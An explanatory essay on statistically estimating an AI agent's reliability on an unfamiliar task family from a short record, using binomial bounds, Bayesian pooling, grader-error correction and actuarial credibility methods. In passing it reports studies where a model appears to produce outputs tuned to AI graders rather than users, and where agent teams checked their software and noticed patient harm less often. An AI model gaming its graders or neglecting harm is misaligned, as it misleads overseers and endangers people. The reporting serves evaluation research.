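# Estimating an AI agent's reliability on unfamiliar kinds of task from a short track record

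## What is being estimated, and what a short record can show

An AI agent is a language model that works through tasks in several steps, using tools such as search, email or a company database. Organisations tend to widen an agent's duties over time. For example, an agent that has matched invoices for a year might start on purchase orders, then on supplier queries. Each time, the organisation has plenty of results from the old work and few from the new, and it has to decide how much of the new work the agent may do before a person checks it. Insurers and surgeons faced a similar statistical problem long before AI agents existed, when they had to estimate a rate from a few cases but had records of many similar ones.

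Teams that deploy agents have so far usually relied on human oversight. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners behind 86 deployed systems during 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. Reliability was the top development challenge. About 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks, partly because few suitable ones existed. These figures are rough because the respondents came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks. Still, a team without a benchmark has little evidence of reliability except its own graded results.

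### Terms

An organisation tests an *agent configuration*, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and surrounding software. A change to any of these makes a new configuration. For example, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. After the maintainers changed the software around the model and corrected some grading, its score rose so much that they declared the benchmark solved.

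A *task family* is a set of tasks grouped together because the organisation expects the agent's record on some of them to predict its success on the others. A *run* is one attempt at one task. A *track record* is the set of graded outcomes from tasks that one configuration has attempted under known conditions. An *autonomy level* is a rule for which of the agent's actions need human approval, which someone checks afterwards and which nobody checks. The levels are usually ordered from least to most autonomy. The *target family* is the new task family, for which the organisation must set an autonomy level.

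*Reliability* means the probability that the agent correctly completes a task drawn from a family's real workload, under stated conditions. This is close to the classical engineering definition, which presupposes a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and fixed operating conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model agents currently have none of the three. This is a serious objection and seems right for an agent working on the open web, but it has less force for a single task family. An organisation that handles supplier disputes, for example, can define a wrong outcome, see which disputes arrive and keep the configuration fixed while it measures.

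### A running example, and three different quantities

Suppose a back-office agent has five established task families with 200 graded tasks in each, and has just begun on supplier contract disputes.

| Task family | Tasks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 200 | 194 | 97% |
| Family B | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| Family C | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| Family D | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| Family E | 200 | 158 | 79% |
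| All five | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Supplier contract disputes (target) | 12 | 12 | 100% |

"How good is the agent at contract disputes?" can refer to the disputes it has already tried or to those still to come. It succeeded on all 12 it has tried, and apart from grading mistakes, there is nothing to estimate about that count. Its success rate on future disputes is its reliability on this family of tasks, which nobody has observed and which the 12 results only sample. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards institute, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Error bars are wider for generalized accuracy because they also account for which questions happened to be drawn. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark but not on the wider population of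 similar questions.

The third quantity is the agent's success rate on a family it has never tried, and it was the only one available before the first dispute arrived. The evidence for it is the five rates in the table, which centre on 90% but range from 79% to 97%. A sixth family could fall anywhere in that range or outside it. Testing two thousand tasks in each of the old families would measure their rates more precisely but leave the sixth nearly as uncertain, because the uncertainty comes from how much families differ, and there would still be only five of them.

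Repeating the 12 disputes would not help much either. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes variability in an agent's behaviour from uncertainty in the estimate of its performance, and repeat runs mostly help measure the variability. They add less to the performance estimate when results for the same task are more alike. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), repeat runs of Anthropic's Sonnet model on 87 tasks gave a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so 78% of the variance was between tasks. If ρ is that share and each task is run m times, N runs in total give about as much information about the workload as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) separate tasks. Running each dispute five times would give 60 results. If ρ were the same for disputes as for those 87 tasks, the 60 results would give about as much information as 60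 / 4.12, or about 15, separate tasks.

### What twelve successes can show

The simplest model treats each task as an independent draw from the workload with the same unknown chance of success, p. The number of successes s in n tasks then follows the *binomial distribution*:

P(s successes in n tasks) = C(n, s) · pˢ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

where C(n, s) counts the orders in which the successes could have come. For 12 successes in 12 tasks the formula shrinks to p¹². An agent whose true rate is 97% produces a perfect dozen 69% of the time. At 90% the figure is 28%, and at 79%, the rate in Family E, it is 6%. A perfect dozen favours the higher rates, but an agent that fails one dispute in ten would still produce one more than a quarter of the time.

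To turn this into a bound, find the rate at which a perfect dozen becomes a one-in-twenty event. Setting p¹² = 0.05 gives p = 0.78, the twelfth root of 0.05. Any lower rate would make the observed record rarer still, so 78% is the 95% lower bound on the agent's reliability. (Statistical software often prints a two-sided interval by default, which splits the 5% between both ends; its exact version starts lower, at about 74%.)

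The same reasoning yields a shortcut called the *rule of three*. Let q be the failure rate. With no failures in n tasks, the upper bound solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − q) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, q ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication, and stated it for more than 30 cases. At n = 12 it gives an upper bound of 25% where the exact answer is 22%, so it errs toward caution. Lowering the bound to 10% takes about 30 tasks without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

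The textbook error bar fails on a record like this one. Its standard error is the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/n, where p̂ is the observed success rate. When p̂ is 1, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point this out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and show by simulation that the problem extends beyond perfect scores. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an approximate formula that still gives sensible results near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian calculation.

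The software toolkit accompanying *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) goes further and reports no statistics at all below 15 items, a cutoff loosely informed by simulations. The record has only 12 contract disputes. The cutoff makes sense as a guard against publishing noise, but a deployer has to set some autonomy level even when the statistics are too weak to publish, and a lower bound of 78% is more useful for that than no estimate.

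The Bayesian calculation starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown success rate before the record comes in, and updates it to a *posterior*, the distribution afterwards. The Beta distribution is the convenient prior for success-or-failure data because updating it takes only addition. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a/(a + b), and after s successes and f failures it becomes Beta(a + s, b + f). Beta(1, 1) is flat, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Twelve successes and no failures turn it into Beta(13, 1), whose mean is 13/14, or about 93%. The posterior probability that the true rate is below x is x¹³, so there is about a 25% chance that it is below 0.9, the agent's average elsewhere.

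That 25% depends on the flat prior, which is less neutral than it looks. Before the first dispute, it implied a 90% chance that the agent's success rate was below 90%, and a 50% chance that the agent would fail more often than it succeeded. Nobody who had seen the table would believe that. The flat prior is a fair way to find out what the 12 tasks imply on their own, but it leaves out what the organisation already knows.

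### Two extremes

Two easy ways to estimate the agent's success rate on disputes are *no pooling*, which uses only the 12 disputes, and *complete pooling*, which assumes that every family has the same success rate and so applies the 90% average to disputes as well.

The two estimates are close, 93% with no pooling and a flat prior against 90% with complete pooling, but their uncertainty is very different. With no pooling, rates down to about 79% remain plausible, because the calculation ignores a thousand results from the same configuration. Complete pooling gives a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 92%, but that precision depends on assuming that all families share one success rate, which the table contradicts. If all five families shared a 90% rate, chance would scatter their observed rates with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, yet Family E is 11 points below the average.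 Complete pooling also gives the dispute results almost no weight, since adding 12 successes to the pool moves the average from 90.0% to 90.1%.

A tutorial for the statistical software Stan fits both extremes to the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players in the 1970 season, whose later results are known. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits. No pooling put his chance of a hit at 40%, complete pooling put every player's at 27%, and he hit 35% over the rest of the season. For Max Alvis, at the bottom of the list, the figures were 17%, 27% and 20%. A few players moved past the average by chance (Jay Johnstone went from 33% to 22%), so a compromise is not always the best estimate. But the players clearly differed in ability, and their early records clearly exaggerated the differences. The tutorial explains that no pooling amounts to assuming that rates vary without limit from one item to another, and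 complete pooling to assuming that they do not vary at all. For the contract disputes, the estimate should be a weighted average of the two, in which the agent's own record counts for more as it grows.

### What a success rate leaves out

Even an exact success rate would not describe how the agent fails. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use "reliability" more broadly, with four dimensions borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. *Consistency* is getting the same result when the agent repeats the same task. *Robustness* is continuing to perform well when the wording, tools or data formats change. *Predictability* is whether users can judge from the agent's stated confidence when it is likely to be wrong. *Safety*, in their narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

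Rabanser and colleagues split these into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant questions that require web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they kept only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. Each agent ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, injected tool faults and altered data formats. They found that accuracy had climbed steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability had improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

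Princeton University's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracy from 17% to 80% across its 15 agents, and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. The latest models it covers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA those two were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Part of the gap comes from how the metrics are built. They are meant to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails the same task every time gets full marks for outcome consistency. On Princeton University's *GAIA* leaderboard, an agent that solves 26% of the tasks and another that solves 76% have the same overall reliability score, 0.82. The score therefore cannot be used as a probability of success. In *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, an essay on an earlier version of their results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge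 that a straight-line projection would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last.

Studies of newer models still find the individual weaknesses. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each of a set of expert-written engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Opus 5.5 also earned full credit at least once on more tasks (47 against 36), but GPT-6 Astra earned it on all five runs for more tasks (15 against 9). The better choice therefore depends on whether someone can check several attempts and pick one. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, the success rate was about 31 percentage points lower when agents had to succeed on all five runs of a task instead of at least one.

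Poor robustness can lower success rates by more than that. The five strongest models in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) solved 92.9% of tasks in clean form but 46.3% once the researchers added hazards to the environment. The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra rising from fifth to first. On predictability, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied the Princeton framework to CORE-Bench, where accuracy has little room left to rise, and found that no agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than random guessing.

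These results affect what "stated conditions" has to cover for the back-office agent. If all 12 disputes arrived as tidy files with complete contracts attached, the 78% bound applies only to disputes like those. Severity is even harder to estimate from the record. The 12 successes put an upper bound of 22% on how often the agent fails at disputes, but they include no failure from which to judge how much harm one would do. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. In their τ-bench runs, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which an agent settling supplier disputes could easily make too.

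## Defining the task family and building the record

The 78% bound applies only to disputes like the 12 the agent has already handled, so the organisation has to write down what those disputes were like. It first writes a rule for which tasks belong to the family, then lists the features that could change the agent's success, holds the agent's configuration constant, settles how tasks will be graded, and finally logs every task that satisfies the rule.

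### The inclusion rule

An inclusion rule determines whether a task belongs to the family, using only facts available when the task arrives. For the running example, the rule might be: "A supplier contests a charge, payment or delivery by citing a written contract, and that contract is on file." A clerk can apply this to the supplier's first message. "Routine disputes" would be a bad rule, because people tend to call a dispute routine after seeing it go smoothly. They would then exclude cases the agent got wrong, so those failures wouldn't count. "Disputes settled without a lawyer" has the same flaw, since nobody knows on the first day which disputes will need one.

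If a clerk sends the agent the easy disputes and keeps the rest, the record partly reflects the clerk's choices. The organisation can avoid this by sending the agent every qualifying dispute, or a random sample of them, while a person still checks the results. If it does neither, it should at least log the qualifying disputes that the clerk kept. If the organisation writes the rule for which disputes qualify after some results are in, someone who has not seen those results should apply the rule to the original messages.

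### Features that could change success

The organisation should list these before it looks at outcomes. Six usually matter:

- **Tools.** An agent with a contract search tool can find the clause at issue, while one without it has to read the whole file.
- **Data access.** If the agent can open the delivery log, it can check whether the goods arrived. Otherwise it has to take the supplier's word.
- **Ambiguity.** A contract with one price list is easier to apply than one with two amendments that contradict each other.
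- **Length.** If every step succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step task would succeed 90% of the time and a fifty-step task about 60%.
- **Reversibility.** An agent can notice and correct a mistake in a draft, but not in a payment that has left the bank.
- **How someone verifies success.** A recalculated invoice total is easy to check. Whether a late delivery was "reasonable" under the contract is a matter of judgment, and two graders may disagree.

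A scale for reversibility already exists. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft of a proposed standard for banks, sorts agents' actions into twelve classes. It rates drafting a memo for a person as fully reversible, notifying a customer as hard to reverse, and releasing a wire transfer as irreversible.

### How narrow to make the family

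Every feature on the list is a possible reason to split the family. Actuaries face the same choice when they group insurance policies. Under section 3.5 of the US Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures* (ASOP No. 25, 2013), they must consider whether their data contain segments unlike the whole, because treating such segments separately can sometimes improve prediction. They must also weigh how homogeneous the data are against the size of the data set. The standard gives no formula for this and leaves it to professional judgment.

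Splitting the record into narrower categories leaves less evidence about each one. Suppose the agent had handled 60 disputes, all successfully, which would put the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 95%. The organisation then splits them by type of claim (price, quantity or delivery), by whether the contract has amendments and by whether the amount is large or small. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells, with 5 disputes in each if they spread evenly. Five successes in five tasks give a lower bound of 0.05^(1/5), or 55%, so with the same results the organisation can no longer rule out a 45% failure rate in any one cell.

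Splitting is still right when the cells differ enough. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of disputes overall but only 70% in one cell. The overall average is then 20 points too high for that cell. An estimate from the cell's own five tasks avoids that bias, but its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5), which is also about 20 points. So with five tasks per cell, a cell has to be roughly 20 points worse than average before its own record is more accurate. With 50 tasks per cell, the standard error falls to 6 points, and much smaller differences justify a split.

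A new family should usually start broad, with each task's features recorded as columns in the log. The organisation can split the family later, when it has more tasks, but it may be unable to recover a feature that nobody recorded. Actions with very different consequences are an exception. Drafting a reply to a supplier and paying the supplier should be separate families from the start, even if the agent is equally good at both, because a single success rate would mix minor failures with serious ones. A misplaced boundary can also hide a group of tasks that the agent does badly.

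### Fixing the configuration

A record describes one agent configuration, so the organisation has to write down which one. Hsu and colleagues would identify a deployed agent by its model and version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, hosting environment and accountable owner, along with the time when that configuration was in force. They would also record any conflict between the paperwork and the running system, such as a read-only policy for an agent whose credential allows writing.

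Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software around a model can affect its results. The benchmark places an agent in unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's public table, *Results*, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, from a run with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard software, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

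ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The standard software let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The adapted software also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. On the standard software, the score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to a best of 62.7% at maximum. On the adapted software, every effort setting scored at least 96.7%, and the best score was 99.9%. Because the effect of one setting can depend on another, an organisation has to test the combination it will run rather than measure each effect separately and add them up.

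OpenAI had already found a similar jump with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the model's score on the public games as 13.3% with the official software and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed histories. A developer has an interest in blaming the test software for a low score, but ARC Prize's own later runs support OpenAI's finding. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, because the standard software compares models on equal terms and the adapted software shows what a model can do with its provider's features. A deployer also needs a score for the model running in the deployer's own software. The 37-point gap for GPT-6 Astra is about twice the 18-point gap between the back-office agent's best and worst families.

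Adding more copies of the same agent also makes a new configuration. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave identical programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They could not meet both their safety target (catch at least 95% of cases) and their cost target. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. In the other task, they built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. There, the gap between the team and the single agent was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, compared with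 12 to 17 for the other models.

In tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, a single agent's score did not indicate how a team would behave, and a team's result on one task did not carry over to the other. In the sepsis task, teams tested the assembled system, noticed harm or tried to fix it less often than single agents did, and these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between them. The researchers made the targets conflict on purpose, so the scores reflect which target the agents favoured and are weak evidence of failure rates in ordinary work. They also tested only Anthropic's models. Even so, an organisation that replaces its back-office agent with a team of agents should start a new record.

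### Fixing the grading

Before grading begins, the organisation should set out what counts as correct, who judges it and how long to wait before grading. A dispute could count as handled correctly if the proposed settlement follows the contract, the reply contains no false statement and the supplier does not reopen the case within 30 days. The grade should apply to what the agent proposed, before any reviewer corrected it. Otherwise the record reflects the work of both the agent and the reviewer, and will overstate how reliable the agent would be without the reviewer.

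Graders also make mistakes, whether they are people or language models. Let *a* be the grader's false-positive rate, the share of wrong outcomes it passes, and *b* its false-negative rate, the share of correct outcomes it rejects. If the agent's true success rate is *p*, the grader will pass a share *g* of all tasks:

g = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (g − a) / (1 − a − b)

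The formula works only if *a* + *b* is below 1, meaning the grader does better than chance. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for results graded by a language model in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

In Family B, the agent has 184 successes in 200 tasks, or 92%. If the grader passed 20% of wrong outcomes and never rejected a correct one, the corrected rate would be (0.92 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 90%. The agent would really have failed 20 tasks, of which the grader recorded 16. If the grader also rejected 5% of correct outcomes, the corrected rate would be 0.72 / 0.75, or 96%. The raw 92% would then be too low, and correcting only for false positives would move the estimate further from the truth. Lee and colleagues show that the raw score is too high when the true rate is below a / (a + b) and too low when it is above, where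 a is the share of wrong outcomes the grader passes and b is the share of correct outcomes it rejects. In this example, the threshold is 80%.

An organisation rarely knows *a* and *b* exactly. It estimates them by having people label a sample of outcomes that the grader has also judged. If the sample contains m₀ wrong outcomes and m₁ correct ones, and the grader judged *n* tasks in all, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

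[g(1 − g)/n + (1 − p)² · a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² · b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from the limited number of human labels. The denominator magnifies all three, and the worse the grader, the more it magnifies them. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where *a* is 30%, *b* is 10% and the pass rate is 30%, getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points took about 200 human labels, even with unlimited graded tasks.

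Examples of wrong outcomes are hard to get for a new task family. The 12 disputes include no wrong outcomes, so they cannot show how often the grader would pass a bad settlement. A few examples are not enough. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited recommendation systems and, for one catalogue, estimated the judge's error rate on one class of items from only 3 labels. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue came out below zero. Borrowing error rates from another family is also risky. In the same audit, the judge erred on 2.3% of items in one catalogue and 21.8% in another.

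A better option is for the organisation to plant deliberately wrong settlements among the real ones, without telling the grader, and count how many of the wrong ones pass. Hsu and colleagues propose much the same test for human approvers, with the system blocking the planted actions before they take effect. The planted cases can outnumber real failures without biasing the correction, provided the grader misses both at the same rate. The rates could differ if invented mistakes are easier to spot than an agent's own.

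With a perfect record, the corrected rate is 100% or more, so it isn't a useful estimate. The organisation can instead correct the lower bound on the pass rate, which is 77.9% for 12 passes in 12 tasks. If the grader passes 30% of wrong outcomes, the lower bound on true reliability is (0.779 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 68%. This calculation sets *b* to zero, which is the cautious choice because any higher value would raise the bound.

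If a grader misses enough errors, even an unbroken run of passes may not support a lower bound above zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language-model judge checking customer transactions in production caught only about 20% of failure patterns. The study measured this by type of failure, not by individual conversation turn, so the figure is a rough guide to *a*. But if a grader did pass 80% of wrong settlements, an agent that got every dispute wrong would have a 7% chance of 12 passes in a row (0.8¹²). Because that chance is above 5%, the 95% lower bound would be zero.

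The errors may not be random either. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that language-model judges tend to favour outputs from their own model family and can favour longer answers or a particular style. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. The values of *a* and *b* therefore apply only to one pairing of grader and agent, and the organisation should measure them again when either changes. The people who label the sample should not see the grader's verdicts first, because the verdicts may sway them.

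### Logging every task, once

The log should have one row for each task that satisfies the inclusion rule, and the row should be created when the task arrives. Each row records whether the task was correct, wrong, abandoned or escalated to a person. Only correct tasks count as successes, but the other outcomes need separate labels because an escalation usually costs much less than a wrong settlement.

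Leaving out unfinished tasks can considerably inflate the estimate of an agent's reliability. If the agent had also escalated three disputes that nobody logged, its real record would be 12 successes in 15, and the 95% lower bound would be 56% instead of 78%. Srinivasan and colleagues excluded runs that timed out or failed, which makes sense for comparing the software that the agents finished, but a deployer still has to deal with the disputes that an agent doesn't finish.

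Repeat runs should go in the same row as the first, because they are not new tasks. To see why, draw *n* tasks at random from the workload. Task *i* has its own chance of success, pᵢ. These chances average *p*, the agent's reliability, and vary from task to task with variance τ². Now run each task *m* times. For a given task, the share of successful runs scatters around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m. Let σ² be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the workload. By the law of total variance, one task's observed success rate has variance τ² + σ²/m, the first part from which task came up and the second from chance within it. Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides both parts by *n*:

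Variance of the average success rate = τ²/n + σ²/(n·m)

More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both, which is why repeating the 12 disputes would add so little.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with each task's chance of success drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave the same average but a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct one. For a uniform spread between 0 and 1, τ² is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.112 for one run per task, 0.068 for 20 runs and 0.065 for an unlimited number. (The 0.073 differs from 0.068 because it was estimated from a single simulated sample.) The first few repeats are useful here, but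 after 20 runs per task, reducing the standard error much further requires new tasks.

The formula assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from the workload. More runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu point out. Related tasks need a different model, because five disputes over the same clause with the same supplier are closer to five runs of one task than to five tasks. The log should therefore include the supplier and the contract.

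### A record for the contract disputes

A minimal record fits on one page. Filled in for the running example, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task family | Supplier contract disputes |
| Inclusion rule | A supplier contests a charge, payment or delivery by citing a written contract, and that contract is on file |
| Route to the agent | Every qualifying dispute, in order of arrival |
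| Model and prompts | One dated model version; saved copy of the prompts |
| Tools and permissions | Reads contracts, invoices and the delivery log; drafts settlements; cannot send or pay |
| Surrounding software | Version number; one agent, no automatic retries |
| Features logged per task | Supplier, contract, type of claim, amendments, amount, number of steps |
| Correct outcome | Settlement follows the contract, reply contains no false statement, supplier does not reopen within 30 days |
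| Graders | Two accounts staff, working separately, on the agent's draft before any correction |
| Grader error | Not yet measured |
| Qualifying tasks | 12, from 12 different suppliers |
| Outcomes | 12 correct, 0 wrong, 0 abandoned, 0 escalated |
| Runs counted per task | 1 |
| 95% lower bound | 78%, assuming no grading errors |

The graders' error rate is the first missing figure to estimate. Testing the graders on ten planted settlements would be a reasonable start, but even if they caught all ten, their false-positive rate could still be as high as 26% at the same 95% confidence.

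## Choosing related evidence and judging how far it predicts

Twelve graded disputes are too few to say much about the agent's reliability on disputes, so the organisation has to draw on other records. It can use the same agent's results on Families A to E, other agents' results on contract disputes, public benchmark scores, and the scores developers publish for their own models. Results from earlier versions of the agent can also help, but how far they apply depends on what has changed since.

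### What makes evidence worth using

Insurers call the evidence they use to supplement a thin record the *complement of credibility*. *The Complement of Credibility* (Boor, 1996) sets out six criteria for choosing it. The evidence should predict the target accurately, it should be unbiased (no tendency to come out too high or too low), and its errors should be independent of the errors in the thin record. The data should also be available, the calculation should be easy, and the link to the target should be easy to explain. Insurers have to explain that link to regulators and customers, and an organisation that lets an agent act alone may have to explain it to an auditor.

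Independence is the easiest of these to overlook. Let e₁ be the typical error of the thin record as an estimate, e₂ the typical error of the related evidence, and r the correlation between the two errors. Boor shows that if both are unbiased and the organisation weights them in the best possible way, the squared error of the combined estimate is:

e₁² · e₂² · (1 − r²) / (e₁² + e₂² − 2·r·e₁·e₂)

For contract disputes, e₁ is about 9 points, the standard error of a success rate measured on 12 tasks when the true rate is 90%. e₂ is about 7 points, because the success rates of Families A to E have a standard deviation of about 7 points and their average would typically miss a sixth family's rate by about that much. The combined estimate has an error of 5.5 points if the two errors are independent, but 6.7 points if their correlation is 0.5, which is hardly better than using the old families alone.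 Boor found that independence matters most when the larger error is no more than two or three times the smaller, as it is here.

For an agent, correlated errors are most likely to come from the grading. A grader who passes too many wrong outcomes inflates both the old families' rates and the dispute record, so combining them doesn't cancel the error. Double counting is another cause. The Actuarial Standards Board tells actuaries to check how much of the short record is included in the related evidence. For instance, an average over all the agent's work should leave out the 12 disputes.

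The same standard is stricter about similarity. Related evidence should resemble the target in the characteristics that matter, and if it doesn't and can't be adjusted to, the actuary should not use it. The adjustment can be simple. In one of Boor's examples, an insurer has a good fire-insurance rate for art stores and needs one for picture-framing stores, which differ mainly in having wood and sawdust around. The insurer takes the art-store rate and adds 10% of the difference between it and the lumberyard rate. The 10% is a guess, but its purpose is clear enough that others can challenge it.

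### The same agent on other families

The results from Families A to E do well on most of Boor's criteria. They are already in the log, anyone can average them, and the link to the new work is easy to explain because the same model produced them. Which tasks happened to come up in those families is also independent of which 12 disputes came up. Their weakness is bias. Boor notes that an actuary who falls back on the average of a larger group should expect the class in question to differ from that average, but doesn't know by how much or in which direction.

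An organisation can get a rough measure of this bias by treating each old family in turn as if it were new and predicting its result from the average of the others. Families A to D average 92.75%, which overestimates Family E, at 79%, by nearly 14 points. The predictions for the other families miss by 8.75 points for A, 2.5 for B, 5 for C and 2.5 for D. The average miss across all five is 6.5 points. Five families are too few to estimate that figure precisely, but the check takes a few minutes and uses the organisation's own work.

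A narrower group may predict better. In another of Boor's examples, one class of insurance policies had cost $50 per unit of exposure, its rate group $55 and the insurer's whole business $68. He preferred the rate group because the whole business figure, despite having less random variation, appeared to be about $15 too high for the class. For the agent, suppose that Families D and E involve interpreting documents, as disputes do, while A, B and C are simple matching. D and E together have 334 successes in 400 tasks, or 83.5%, which may be a fairer starting point than 90%. But that figure comes from only two families, whose success rates are 9 points apart. As with the inclusion rule, the organisation should choose the group by task features before it looks at the success rates.

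Skill carries over only partly between kinds of work. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on 363 office-type tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsing. Its success rate rose from 10% to 27.5% on 40 held-back tasks of the same kind, and by between 2.8 and 9.6 points on five outside benchmarks. Two of the five tested software engineering, which the training tasks did not include. The largest of the five gains was on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark that shared some tools with the training tasks. These sizes are rough, because the gain on the held-back tasks was only seven more tasks solved and the researchers did a single training run. The experiment also measured how far an improvement spreads, which is not quite the same as how well one success rate predicts another. Still,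 it supports preferring evidence from task families that share tools with the new one.

### Other agents on the same tasks

Suppose another agent has already handled contract disputes and succeeded on 70% of them. That could mean disputes are hard or that the other agent is weak. *Item response theory*, which exam boards use to score tests such as the SAT, separates the two. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, has three steps:

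1. Give each agent an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, β, on the same scale.
2. Subtract the difficulty from the ability.
3. Pass the difference through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability: P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and an agent 2.2 units above it succeeds 90% of the time. If the task becomes one unit harder, the first agent's success rate drops from 50% to 27% and the second's from 90% to 77%, so the stronger agent loses fewer percentage points. On this scale, the model trained by Mehta and colleagues gained 1.2 units on the familiar kind of task and between 0.1 and 0.5 on the outside benchmarks.

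Software estimates the abilities and difficulties from a table of which agents succeeded on which tasks, by searching for the values that make those results most likely. Only differences between the values matter, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. So disputes and the old work can be put on one scale only if at least one agent has attempted both.

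Suppose the other agent succeeded on 80% of the tasks in Families A to E and 70% of disputes. Disputes are then harder than the old work by ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.54 units. The back-office agent's 90% on the old work corresponds to 2.20 units, and subtracting 0.54 leaves 1.66, which converts back to 84%. Subtracting the other agent's 10-point drop directly would have given 80%. The calculation is approximate, since it treats all tasks within a group as equally hard, and it fails if the other agent is unusually bad at contracts. Results from several agents would guard against that, provided they cover plenty of disputes, because running five more agents on the same 12 disputes would mostly show how hard those 12 are.

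The method assumes that a task's difficulty stays much the same from one agent to another. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) tested this on an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. They had 574 runs of a 519-question benchmark, recorded over 52 days as the agent changed. They estimated each question's difficulty from the first half of these runs, sorted the questions into bands of similar difficulty, and picked one from the middle of each band. They then used these subsets to estimate scores on the full benchmark, first for later versions of the same agent and then for five other groups of agents with different tools and software.

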